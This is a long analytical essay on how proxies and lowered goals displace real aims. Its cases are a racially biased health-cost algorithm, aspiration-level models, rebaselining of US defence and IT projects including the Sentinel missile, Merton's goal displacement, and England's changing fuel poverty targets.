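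The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

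Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the risk scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did well at predicting cost. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it did badly as a measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and at the 97th percentile of risk they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

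These findings are compatible because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

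To see how much the target variable mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same patients and features, each with a different target. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
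|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It made the model noticeably worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly any worse at finding patients with avoidable costs, which a care programme has some hope of reducing. A hospital that cared only about saving money would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

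People often quote two larger figures from the study, 17.7% and 46.5%, which measure different things. The first is the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile. The second is what that share became in a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, data no model could have had in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

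The other figure is an 84% reduction in bias. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and they measured bias by health.

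The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Medical records include only diagnosed conditions, so patients who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. If this affects Black patients more, the study underestimates the gap.

The new target left an earlier substitution in place. A care programme should presumably go to the patients it would help most. Finding them requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without the programme, which is much harder than prediction. Hospitals assumed instead that the sickest patients would benefit most. The purpose thus changed from benefit to need, and then to cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues corrected only the second change. An extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick patients, but a model that predicts chronic conditions would still rank them highest.

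### Why the test set cannot reveal the substitution

Suppose *X* stands for a patient's features, *C* for cost and *N* for need. A typical training procedure looks for the function *f* that minimizes the average of (*C* − *f*(*X*))². The test error is the same average for patients in the test set. *N* appears in neither calculation, so the test error would be the same whether cost tracked need perfectly or not at all.

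A hypothetical hospital serves two groups of 500 patients, and 100 patients in each group have serious needs. In group A, all 100 get treatment and have high costs. In group B, only 50 do, because the other 50 live too far from a clinic. The hospital labels patients as "high need" if their costs are high, so it labels 100 patients in group A and 50 in group B.

A model that predicts these labels perfectly gets 100% on the test. It finds all the patients with serious needs in group A, but only half of those in group B. A second model that correctly identified all 200 patients would disagree with the labels for the 50 untreated patients in group B, so its test accuracy would be 95%. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy would reject the better one.

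More data would not help if the new labels also came from costs. Checking accuracy separately for each group would not help either, because the first model scores 100% in both. The real algorithm passed a similar check, as its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. The same problem affects models that predict human ratings, even before anyone optimises the learned reward.

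Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, there is "simply no way to know" when the model is making mistakes. That is true if the test set is the only data available. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the mistakes because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them evidence of patients' health that didn't depend on their bills.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later paper on targets and proxies, goes further and argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have found the model valid. This seems right about tests of predictive accuracy but too pessimistic about validity in general. Comparing a proxy with other evidence about the same concept is a standard way to assess validity, and Obermeyer and colleagues did roughly that.

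### What happened to the algorithm

In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm its subsidiary Optum sold as Impact Pro was not discriminatory, or to stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate, but the company was judging the model by its target variable, cost, while the regulators' complaint was about patients' needs.

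Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a press report reproduced by AI Incident Database, because hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. The study suggests that doctors at this hospital corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar risk scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

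The researchers began working with the manufacturer, without pay, on a better target for future versions. But cost prediction continued elsewhere. Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee in written testimony (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024) that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use that February. He added that many developers still described models that predicted costs as models of "health risks" or "health needs".

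He proposed that public health programmes should pay only for algorithms whose developers state openly what the algorithms predict, and that someone should test each one on independent data. (He co-founded a company that offers such tests free.) The demand for openness is probably the more important part, because the same model would pass a test on independent data that also used cost as the label. A hospital can also question the target before anyone trains a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

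### When a makeshift target is a good one

This doesn't mean that developers should use only data collected for the purpose. Guerdan and colleagues defend what they call *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making the most of whatever is at hand. They argue that limited data can push people towards good ideas they would not have found through top-down planning.

Their best example comes from an online mathematics platform. A data scientist wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading-test scores, and more tests would have taken up lesson time. A paper that a colleague had worked on prompted the data scientist to train a model to estimate reading ability from how students behaved in an early lesson. The team compared the estimates with the test scores they had, found the agreement reasonable,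 and used the model for the other students. Based on its estimates, the new text seemed to have helped weak readers considerably.

The team used the data that were easiest to get, as in the streetlight effect, but they had a way to check whether those data could answer their question. The check was not conclusive, because the schools that supplied scores may have differed from those that did not. But the data scientist was only evaluating changes to lessons, and said that a decision such as university admissions would require stricter standards.

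The most useful evidence for a makeshift target is that it agrees with a more trustworthy measure in a sample that resembles the people the model will be used on. Developers should check this agreement separately for each group that might differ. Cost and health are strongly correlated among patients as a whole, so checking only the overall correlation would have made cost look like a good measure of need.

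It also helps to ask what else could affect the target. One participant rejected the length of a hospital visit as a measure of sickness because crowding or a staff shortage can keep people in an emergency department for twelve hours. Another checked that the rate of a disease in diagnostic codes matched its known prevalence.

A valid measure should also predict other things we would expect from the concept. The researcher who defined work ethic as the gap between grades and test scores found that students who ranked low on this measure were more likely to drop out. This is limited evidence that it measures work ethic, because illness or a night job could both lower a student's grades and make the student leave. The researcher also noticed that these students were more willing to copy homework, which is harder to explain by illness. Testing a model in practice can provide stronger evidence.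 One participant had built a model to pick out the clinically relevant parts of medical records, and tested whether highlighting them saved clinicians time.

Sometimes the people with labels differ from the people the model is meant for. One team built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. Then a data scientist on the team realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. The team could not find a solution and dropped the project, despite strong support for it. The data scientist later came across a statistical method that would have suited the problem, so the team had lacked this knowledge rather than data.

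Few people will abandon a popular project over a flaw that doesn't affect its measured accuracy. Guerdan and colleagues found that participants in several projects had relaxed their standards of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity, a pattern the researchers call *standard erosion*. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion at the start. They oppose making teams fix the target variable before training, because data scientists often have to work with their data to learn what it can support. A team could then change its target as often as it liked, but anyone with the original minimums could see if it had lowered one to keep the project alive.

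## Lowering goals and resetting project baselines

A lowered goal is easy to detect only if someone looks up the old number, and often nobody does. Goals tend to drift towards actual performance in small steps. Large projects also have official procedures for replacing an old plan with a new one, and everyone then reports progress against the new plan.

### A goal that follows performance

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that people rarely search for the best option and instead accept the first one that is good enough. The minimum they will accept is their *aspiration level*, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Someone who lists a house at £300,000 and gets no offers for three months may come to think of £270,000 as a good price.

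Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, as Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe it, a firm's new aspiration is a weighted sum of its previous aspiration, its own past performance and the past performance of comparable firms. Without the other firms, the rule is:

new goal = *a* × old goal + (1 − *a*) × performance

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much people hold on to the old goal. Suppose a clinic aims to treat 100 patients a day but consistently treats 60. If *a* is 0.5, its goal falls to 80, then 70, then 65 over three periods, and the shortfall drops from 40 patients to 20, 10 and 5. A manager who reported only the shortfall could claim to have eliminated seven-eighths of it, although the clinic still treats 60 patients a day.

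After *n* periods the shortfall is *aⁿ* times its initial size, so a larger *a* only slows its decline. With *a* at 0.9, the shortfall takes about seven periods to halve, but it still approaches zero.

The clinic's performance might also respond to its goal. Suppose staff work harder when they are behind, and make up a tenth of the shortfall each period. With a fixed goal of 100, they would eventually reach it. If the goal also adapts, with *a* at 0.5, it falls five times as fast as performance rises, and the two meet at about 67.

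Comparison with others can stop the fall. If the clinic gives half the weight to its old goal, a quarter to its own performance of 60 patients a day and a quarter to other clinics that treat 100, its goal settles at 80. If the other clinics also treat 60, its goal still falls to 60. Goals can also rise. Under the rule without comparison, a clinic that aimed for 100 and kept treating 140 would raise its goal to 120, then 130, then 135.

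Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, tested a more general version of this rule on groups acting as the top management teams of simulated organisations. In the *attainment discrepancy* model, the new goal depends on the old goal and on how far performance fell short of it or exceeded it. The clinic's rule is a special case, in which the new goal is the old goal plus 1 − *a* times the discrepancy (performance minus the old goal). Lant compared the model with rival accounts of how the teams formed their goals, and her results supported it. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* later found the same two influences in data from a real company.

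Some of the related research is weaker. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* argues that studies of whether firms change course after missing their aspirations have not tested the aspiration explanation against others, such as rational choice, and may therefore find aspiration-driven decisions where there are none. Lant did compare rival models, but she studied how goals form rather than what firms do after missing them.

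Even a very good fit would not prove that the managers were wrong to lower their goals, because the data would not distinguish between their reasons. After enough days of treating 60 patients, a sensible manager may conclude that the clinic cannot treat 100. Another may think 100 is possible but set a goal of 65 because she could lose her job for missing her goal.

### Why some eroded goals recover

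The clinic had only one goal at a time, but in many organisations management keeps announcing the official goal while staff quietly work towards a lower one. In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan built a computer simulation of this kind of goal erosion. They have in mind cases such as a training programme to raise customer satisfaction from 60% to 80% in a year.

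Their model separates three quantities from current performance:

- The *stated goal* is the one that management announces.
- The *implicit goal* is the one that staff actually work towards.
- *Traditional performance* is an average of past performance that gives more weight to recent days. It represents what staff have come to believe they can do.

Staff begin by accepting the stated goal completely. After that, with some delay, the implicit goal moves towards this weighted average:

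*w* × stated goal + (1 − *w*) × traditional performance

The weight *w* is how much staff believe in the stated goal. Performance rises, at up to a maximum rate, when it is below the implicit goal, and decays if nobody works to maintain it. Performance starts at 100, and the best possible level is 1,000.

When *w* is 0, performance improves at first because staff still have the stated goal in mind. But their implicit goal is falling towards traditional performance, which is low because it includes the early days. Once the implicit goal has fallen to the current level of performance, staff have no reason to improve further. The implicit goal can even fall below that level, because traditional performance lags behind current performance. The programme fails because performance stops short of the stated goal, which has not changed.

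When *w* is 0.5, the implicit goal also drops sharply at first, but then recovers, and performance eventually approaches the stated goal. For example, if the stated goal is 1,000 and traditional performance is 300, the implicit goal moves toward 650. That is well above what staff are used to, so they improve. Once they are used to 650, the implicit goal moves toward 825, and after that toward about 912.

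The process can stop only when performance, traditional performance and the implicit goal are all at the same level, *x*. Then *x* = *w* × stated goal + (1 − *w*) × *x*, where *w* is the weight on the stated goal. If *w* is greater than 0, *x* must equal the stated goal, so even a weight of 0.1 would eventually bring staff all the way back to it, though this might take a very long time. If *w* is 0, any value of *x* satisfies the equation, so the programme can get stuck at any level.

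The clinic also gave half the weight to a goal, but that goal was always the previous period's, which it had already lowered, so the clinic still ended up at 60. Staff in the simulation give half the weight to a goal that management never changes.

### Deadlines and giving up

Barlas and Yasarcan consider the guaranteed recovery a weakness of this version. Real programmes have deadlines, and people who think they will miss one may stop trying. The researchers therefore gave the programme 200 days and let staff compare the work left with the time left.

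At full effort, staff can improve performance by up to 15 points a day, while decay can lower it by up to 10, so they can count on a net gain of 5. They estimate the days they need by dividing the gap between performance and the stated goal by 5, then divide that estimate by the days remaining. Their motivation is full while this ratio is at most 0.7 and falls to zero at about 2. Low motivation reduces the weight on the stated goal and the capacity to improve. Staff who doubt they will finish on time therefore slow down, which gives them more reason to doubt it.

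Working at full effort, staff could reach a stated goal of 1,000 in about 180 of the 200 days, but this ratio of 0.9 is high enough to reduce motivation from the start. The implicit goal erodes, partly recovers, and then erodes again as the deadline approaches, and performance falls with it. With a stated goal of 750, performance reaches the goal and stays there.

In the next version, staff also judge themselves over a fixed period of 12 days, and give less weight to the stated goal if it looks out of reach in that time. This makes them much easier to discourage. With a goal of 600, performance stagnates and staff eventually give up. With a goal of 450, the implicit goal recovers between about day 50 and day 175, but then staff run out of time and also give up. They succeed only with a goal of 400.

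The equations may explain this. If short-term motivation behaves like long-term motivation, staff ignore the stated goal until they are within about 120 points of it, which is twice what they can gain in 12 days. Their initial enthusiasm has to carry them to that point, which is about 280 for a goal of 400 but 480 for a goal of 600.

A manager can't know in advance that a goal of 400 will work and 450 won't, so Barlas and Yasarcan propose adjusting the stated goal along the way. The manager sets it at the level performance would reach if the current trend continued for up to 90 days. The goal can never exceed 1,000 and must always require at least a small improvement. Starting from a goal of 900 with 200 days available, the manager first lowers the goal to restore motivation, then raises it as performance improves. Performance ends at about 500, compared with the 400 that staff achieved with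 a fixed goal. It reaches 750 with 350 days and 1,000 with 500 days.

So lowering a goal can improve results, which is one of several reasons that can justify it. But by the end of the 200-day run, the stated goal and performance are almost equal. Someone who compared only those two would call the programme a complete success, even though it covered less than half the distance from 100 to 1,000.

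The simulation shows what follows from certain assumptions about motivation, not that real staff behave this way. Barlas and Yasarcan chose plausible parameter values instead of estimating them from data, and they say that anyone applying the model would need to estimate them. Particular numbers, such as 400 and 750, apply only within the model.

### Replacing a project's plan

A project's baseline is its approved plan for cost, schedule and performance. Rebaselining replaces that plan with a new one. Suppose a project is planned to cost $100 million. Halfway through, its managers replan it at $150 million, and it finally costs $156 million. It is 4% over its current baseline and 56% over its original one, and a press release would probably report the 4%.

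For *Information Technology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked 24 agencies about a random sample of 180 of the government's 778 major IT projects. It estimated that 48% of the major projects had been rebaselined at least once, with a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. Of those, 51% had been rebaselined at least twice and 11% at least four times. About a quarter of all major projects were therefore on their third plan or a later one. A housing department system for certifying rental assistance was on its eighth plan.

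The agencies also gave reasons for the most recent rebaselining of each project, and could give more than one:

| Reason | Share of rebaselined projects |
|---|---|
| Change in requirements, objectives or scope | 55% |
| Change in funding | 44% |
| Inaccurate original baseline | 14% |
| Overruns due to the project's own performance | 4% |
| Overruns due to the contractor's performance | 4% |
| Other | 41% |

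The low figures for overruns are hard to trust because the agencies were explaining their own projects. If a system costs twice its original estimate, its manager can truthfully call the original baseline inaccurate.

The most common reason also covers very different kinds of change. The Transportation Security Administration rebaselined its Secure Flight programme partly because Congress's concerns about passengers' personal data led to extra requirements, which made the project harder. An agency that dropped half of a system's functions to stay within budget would be counted under the same reason. We therefore can't tell from the survey how many projects lowered their goals.

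Some of the changes were very large. The cost of the Coast Guard's Rescue 21 system rose from $250 million to $711 million, and its planned completion moved from 2006 to 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration's Wide Area Augmentation System rose in cost from about $1 billion to $3.3 billion and finished more than nine years late. The cost of a Navy business system grew by only 23%. GAO took these examples from projects it had already reviewed in detail, so they probably aren't typical.

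GAO says there can be valid reasons to rebaseline a project, but that agencies can also use a new baseline to mask cost overruns and delays. One valid reason is that the old baseline is no longer useful for management. If a project is already 50% over budget, every monthly report will show a large overrun, and it is hard to tell whether the latest month went well. A realistic new baseline lets managers judge each month's performance again.

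Resetting a baseline causes trouble when people see only the new one. GAO found in 2005 that rebaselining a defence programme reset its measured cost growth to zero, and that the Defense Department did not report the total growth since the first full baseline. Agencies had some incentive to prefer the newer baseline, because the White House budget office expected them to achieve, on average, 90% of their cost, schedule and performance goals for major purchases. The project in the example is well within 10% of its current budget but far from its original one. By 2008 the budget office asked agencies for both baselines. But none of the 24 agencies had a policy that fully described how to develop a new baseline, and 13 had policies that did not cover checking whether the new one was sound.

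Managers can also hide delays by leaving a baseline unchanged. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that several major defence programmes had postponed important interim milestones without setting a new delivery date. These programmes are officially on schedule only because nobody has updated their schedules, so a new baseline would be more honest.

### Testing costs against two baselines

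American law now compares the cost of major weapons with both the original and the current baseline. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Defense Department to tell Congress when a programme's costs grow beyond certain thresholds. According to the Department of Defense, the lower threshold used to be 15% above the current baseline, and programmes could avoid reporting a breach by rebaselining shortly before they reached it.

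Suppose a programme is planned to cost 100 and rebaselines each time its cost grows by 14%. Its successive baselines are 114, 130, 148 and 169. After four rounds it costs 69% more than originally planned, but it has never been more than 14% over its current baseline.

In 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original baseline. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds, which the table compares with the project that went from 100 to 150 to 156:

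| | Increase over current baseline | Increase over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |
| The example project | 4% | 56% |

Either comparison is enough for a breach. If the example were a major weapon, it would be in critical breach despite being almost on budget under its current plan. The programme that rebaselined after every 14% increase would stay just under the 30% threshold for two rounds and exceed it in the third. After a critical breach, the department must either certify that the programme is essential to national security and analyse what caused the growth, or notify Congress that it is ending the programme.

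The law is based on cost per unit rather than total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* describes two measures of unit cost. The first divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the second divides procurement cost alone. The first helps to expose cuts in scope. Suppose an aircraft costs $2 billion to develop and $80 million each to build, and the Air Force plans to buy 100, for a total of $10 billion, or $100 million per aircraft. If it then buys only 50, the total falls to $6 billion, but the cost per aircraft rises to $120 million, which is a significant breach. By total cost alone, the Air Force would appear to have saved $4 billion. Real programmes have breached the thresholds in this way after the department cut the number of units it was buying.

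The test would not be triggered if the Air Force bought all 100 aircraft at the planned price but accepted a shorter range. The original baseline can also be changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-22A fighter was more than 50% over its original baseline but did not count as a breach, because the amended rules allowed the department to replace the original estimate with the current one.

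It is also hard to tell from the number of breaches whether cost control has improved. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes from 1997 onwards, or about 5.7 a year, while the Congressional Research Service puts the average at 2.4 a year for the decade from 2012. Better management may explain the drop, but GAO also found that breaches were more frequent in 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009, years that coincided with changes in the law or a new administration. The number therefore seems to depend partly on the counting rules and on who is in charge.

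### A missile programme without a baseline

The Sentinel is an American nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service for over 50 years. In September 2020 the programme passed Milestone B, the decision that lets a weapon enter full development and normally sets its original baseline. The Air Force expected the programme to cost about $77.7 billion and the missile to be ready for initial use in 2029.

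In January 2024 cost growth in the Sentinel missile programme caused a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach. Defense One (2026) attributes the growth largely to the discovery that the Air Force could not reuse the Minuteman silos. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), the missile was on course to cost about $160 billion. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided the missile was too important to cancel and told the Air Force to restructure the programme, at an estimated cost of $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 figure.

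GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also withdrew the Milestone B approval, along with the baselines. Since then the Air Force has been redesigning the programme and reconsidering some of its requirements. In February 2026 it said it expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reported that a new cost estimate was due in the summer, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that the new figures were not ready. The programme therefore had a cost estimate for more than two years but no approved baseline for measuring overruns.

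The purpose hasn't changed, since the Air Force still intends to replace the whole Minuteman force. The change of plan also responds to something the Air Force learnt about the silos, and a baseline that assumed it could reuse them would now be of little use to managers. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* quotes an official notice that the old approach "could not be carried forward". (The Air Force will still use the old plan as a baseline in its environmental review, even though it considers the plan unachievable.)

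The schedule shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. GAO reported that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* reported that, by the autumn of 2026, the Air Force expected flight tests to begin in 2027. A flight that year would be early by the March 2028 plan but about three years late by the original one. The date for initial use has also become less precise, moving from 2029 to 2030 and then to the early 2030s, which the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) calls a "firm target". With a target that broad, it would be hard to tell whether the program had missed it by a few months.

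The new Milestone B decision could also affect the legal test. If the Pentagon treats it as setting a new original baseline, both comparisons will start again from the new cost. If that cost is $140.9 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the programme could grow to about $162 billion before it reached the first reporting threshold. That is more than twice the 2020 estimate, and slightly more than the $160 billion that the Pentagon restructured the programme to avoid.

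## How agencies and organisations replace outcomes with activities

The Air Force had to go through an official procedure to replace its plan for the Sentinel, and it still wanted the same missile afterwards. An agency can also lose its purpose gradually, without a new plan or a decision, because its staff have learnt a certain way of doing their daily work.

### How a rule becomes an end in itself

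Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how this happens to officials. His argument has four steps:

1. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so they have to be strictly devoted to the rules.
2. This devotion turns the rules into absolutes. Officials stop thinking of them as ways to achieve a purpose.
3. Officials then find it hard to adapt when a case comes up that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
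4. The habits that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

The second step is goal displacement. Merton compares a bureaucracy to an engineer who makes a bridge's supports stronger than they need to be, because it instils more respect for rules than the work strictly requires. Officials then attach this extra respect to the details of the rules instead of the aims behind them.

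Careers reinforce this, because officials who conform can expect promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension, which gives them good reason to be cautious. They also have little reason to compete with each other, and may defend their shared interests against the public and their elected superiors. Merton thinks self-interest is only part of the explanation, because officials also take pride in their craft and resent changes that other people impose on it.

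Training can have a similar effect. Merton uses the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for skills that become blind spots when conditions change. He gives the example of chickens that have learnt to come for food at the sound of a bell, and still come when the bell calls them to slaughter.

Merton's main example of goal displacement is the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had not met this condition because Byrd's expedition had taken him out of the country, even though he travelled on an American ship and stayed at a base on land the United States had some claim to.

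The residence rule presumably exists to select people with a lasting tie to the country, and serving on an American expedition is fairly good evidence of one. But the bureau had a reason beyond the rule itself, since counting the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question that was not its to decide. The example shows that following a rule can defeat its purpose, but not that the officials had forgotten the purpose. Merton illustrates his argument with examples and does not try to measure how often displacement happens.

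The bureau could easily have given Balchen his papers, so it had the means to achieve its purpose. But officials can nearly always follow a rule, whatever else they lack, so compliance is a very safe measure of success.

The sociologists Keith Warner and Eugene Havens added in 1968 that intangible goals are prone to displacement. If a charity wants to strengthen community life, its staff have no obvious way to tell whether they are succeeding. They can count meetings and attendance, so they are likely to put their effort into meetings. A lasting tie to a country is also intangible, but any official can count days of residence.

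### Retreating to objectives an agency can reach

Merton's officials drift away from their purpose without noticing. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote about agencies that fail to produce the outcome they were set up for and then move to an objective they can attain. *Strategic Retreat on Objectives* (Wildavsky, 2018) gave this move its name. The chapter is from *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, a 1979 book that the publisher later reissued.

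Wildavsky's examples come from the American social programmes of the 1960s and 1970s. Health programmes were meant to help people live longer and be ill less often, which depends a great deal on how they live. Government has more control over whether people can see a doctor, so access to medical care became the objective. Peters similarly argues in his introduction that health policy delivers medical interventions rather than health. He adds that each further improvement costs more as a population gets healthier, so a health policy can look like a failure even when the population is in good health.

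Education went through a similar change. Federal programmes gave extra money to schools with many poor children in the hope of raising the children's achievement. Officials could ensure that the money arrived, but not that the children learned more.

Wildavsky asks whether such a move is a retreat or a rout. An army in an orderly retreat gives up ground it cannot hold for a position it can defend, while an army in a rout simply runs. An agency making an orderly retreat would presumably admit which objective it has dropped, explain why, and choose a new one that still does some good. In a rout, it would adopt whatever objective it happened to be meeting already.

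Retreating to a more modest objective can be reasonable. Peters observes that advocates of a policy have to promise to solve a problem, because people who promise only to make things a little better fare badly in politics. If the original objective was a campaign promise that nobody knew how to keep, a more modest one may be the agency's first honest objective. In an endorsement printed in Wildavsky's book, the policy scholar Helen Ingram judges policy by whether today's problems are less divisive and more soluble than earlier ones. By that standard, an agency that swaps an insoluble problem for a soluble one may be making progress, provided that the soluble problem is worth solving.

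### England's promise to end fuel poverty

Fuel poverty policy in England is a good case for Wildavsky's question because the government changed both the goal and the measure but still publishes figures that approximate the old measure.

Under the *Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act 2000*, people live in fuel poverty if their household has a lower income and their home "cannot be kept warm at reasonable cost". The Act was partly meant to save lives. According to a 2008 High Court judgment on the Act, nobody disputed that inadequate heating in such homes sometimes causes illness and avoidable deaths.

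The Act originally required the government to publish a strategy for ensuring that "as far as reasonably practicable persons do not live in fuel poverty", with a target date at most fifteen years later. The strategy was published in November 2001, which made 2016 the deadline. According to the website Stories of Change, the government also committed to seeking to end fuel poverty among vulnerable households by 2010. Government Business' *Cutting the cost of keeping warm* says the parliamentary debate suggested that many people thought the 2016 target was reasonable.

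Officials counted a household as fuel poor if it needed to spend more than 10% of its income on energy to keep adequately warm. The government could pay for insulation and new boilers, but the count also depended on incomes and gas prices. Haringey Council's *Central Government Fuel Poverty Strategy* says the number of fuel-poor households rose rapidly from 2004 to 2010, the year vulnerable households were supposed to be free of fuel poverty.

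The government then changed the definition in 2013 and again in 2021, and in between it set a new target:

| Year | Change | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Original strategy | Nobody in fuel poverty by 2016, as far as reasonably practicable. A household is fuel poor if it needs more than 10% of its income for energy. |
| 2013 | New definition | A household is fuel poor if its required energy costs are above the national median and paying them would leave it below the poverty line. |
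| 2014 | New target | As many fuel-poor homes as reasonably practicable in energy-efficiency band C or better by 2030. |
| 2021 | New definition | A household is fuel poor if its home is in band D or worse and paying its required energy costs would leave it below the poverty line. |

The 2013 definition came from a review for the government by the social policy professor John Hills. He objected that the old count rose and fell too much with energy prices, and that it could include well-off people in large, draughty houses. Critics replied that the new definition left out very poor people whose homes were so small that their bills were below the median. It also made progress hard to see, because even if every home became cheaper to heat, about half would still have above-median costs.

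The legal duty changed at about the same time. Amendments that took effect in February 2014 restricted the original duty to Wales. For England, the *Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act 2000* now requires ministers to set an objective for "addressing the situation" of people in fuel poverty, which a government can do without ending their fuel poverty. The change also removed England's 2016 target almost three years before the deadline, so no minister had to announce that the government had missed it.

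The new target was based on the energy efficiency of homes instead of people's ability to pay. Surveyors rate homes from band A, the most efficient, to band G. The government wanted fuel-poor homes to reach band E by 2020, band D by 2025 and band C by 2030, in each case as far as reasonably practicable. HM Government's 2015 strategy, *Cutting the cost of keeping warm*, explained that the worst homes mattered because more than 320,000 fuel-poor households lived in homes below band E and needed to spend an average of £1,000 a year more on energy than a typical household. The strategy also reported outputs: the government had delivered over 1.8 million heating and efficiency measures in low-income areas and households since 2010.

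The 2021 definition brought the measure into line with the target. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Fuel Poverty Statistics in England, 2026 (2025 data)* (2026) notes that fuel poverty "would be eradicated" if all low-income households reached band C. This is true by definition, because under the new rule a household in band C does not count as fuel poor, however little money it has or however much its energy costs. Energy efficiency had been a means of making warmth affordable, but now meeting the efficiency standard was enough, whether or not the household could afford to keep warm.

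### What happened when energy prices rose

Energy prices rose sharply in 2022. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has calculated the current official measure back to 2010 and publishes it alongside the number of households that would need more than 10% of their income for energy. The table shows both counts in millions of households.

| Year | Officially fuel poor | Needing over 10% of income for energy | Second count divided by first |
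|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.78 | 5.11 | 1.1 |
| 2015 | 3.78 | 4.89 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 3.16 | 4.30 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 3.16 | 4.93 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 3.18 | 6.66 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 2.80 | 8.73 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 2.47 | 8.55 | 3.5 |
| 2025 (projected) | 2.36 | 7.63 | 3.2 |

Between 2020 and 2023 the number of households over the 10% line doubled, while the official number fell by 11%. Each year's figures combine two financial years, so the effect of the price rise is spread out and peaks in 2023. By 2025 prices had fallen somewhat, but the number over the line was still 77% higher than in 2020, while the official number was 25% lower.

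The 10% column differs slightly from the measure the government gave up in 2013. It deducts housing costs from income, which the old measure did not, so it gives higher figures.

To see why the official count hardly changed, suppose a household has £21,500 a year after housing costs and needs £2,000 of energy. (This example ignores the official adjustment for household size.) It would have £19,500 left, just above the 2025 poverty line of £19,009, and energy would take 9% of its income. If its energy costs rose by £1,000, it would have £18,500 left, below the poverty line, and energy would take 14% of its income, above the 10% line. But it would be officially fuel poor only if its home was in band D or worse.

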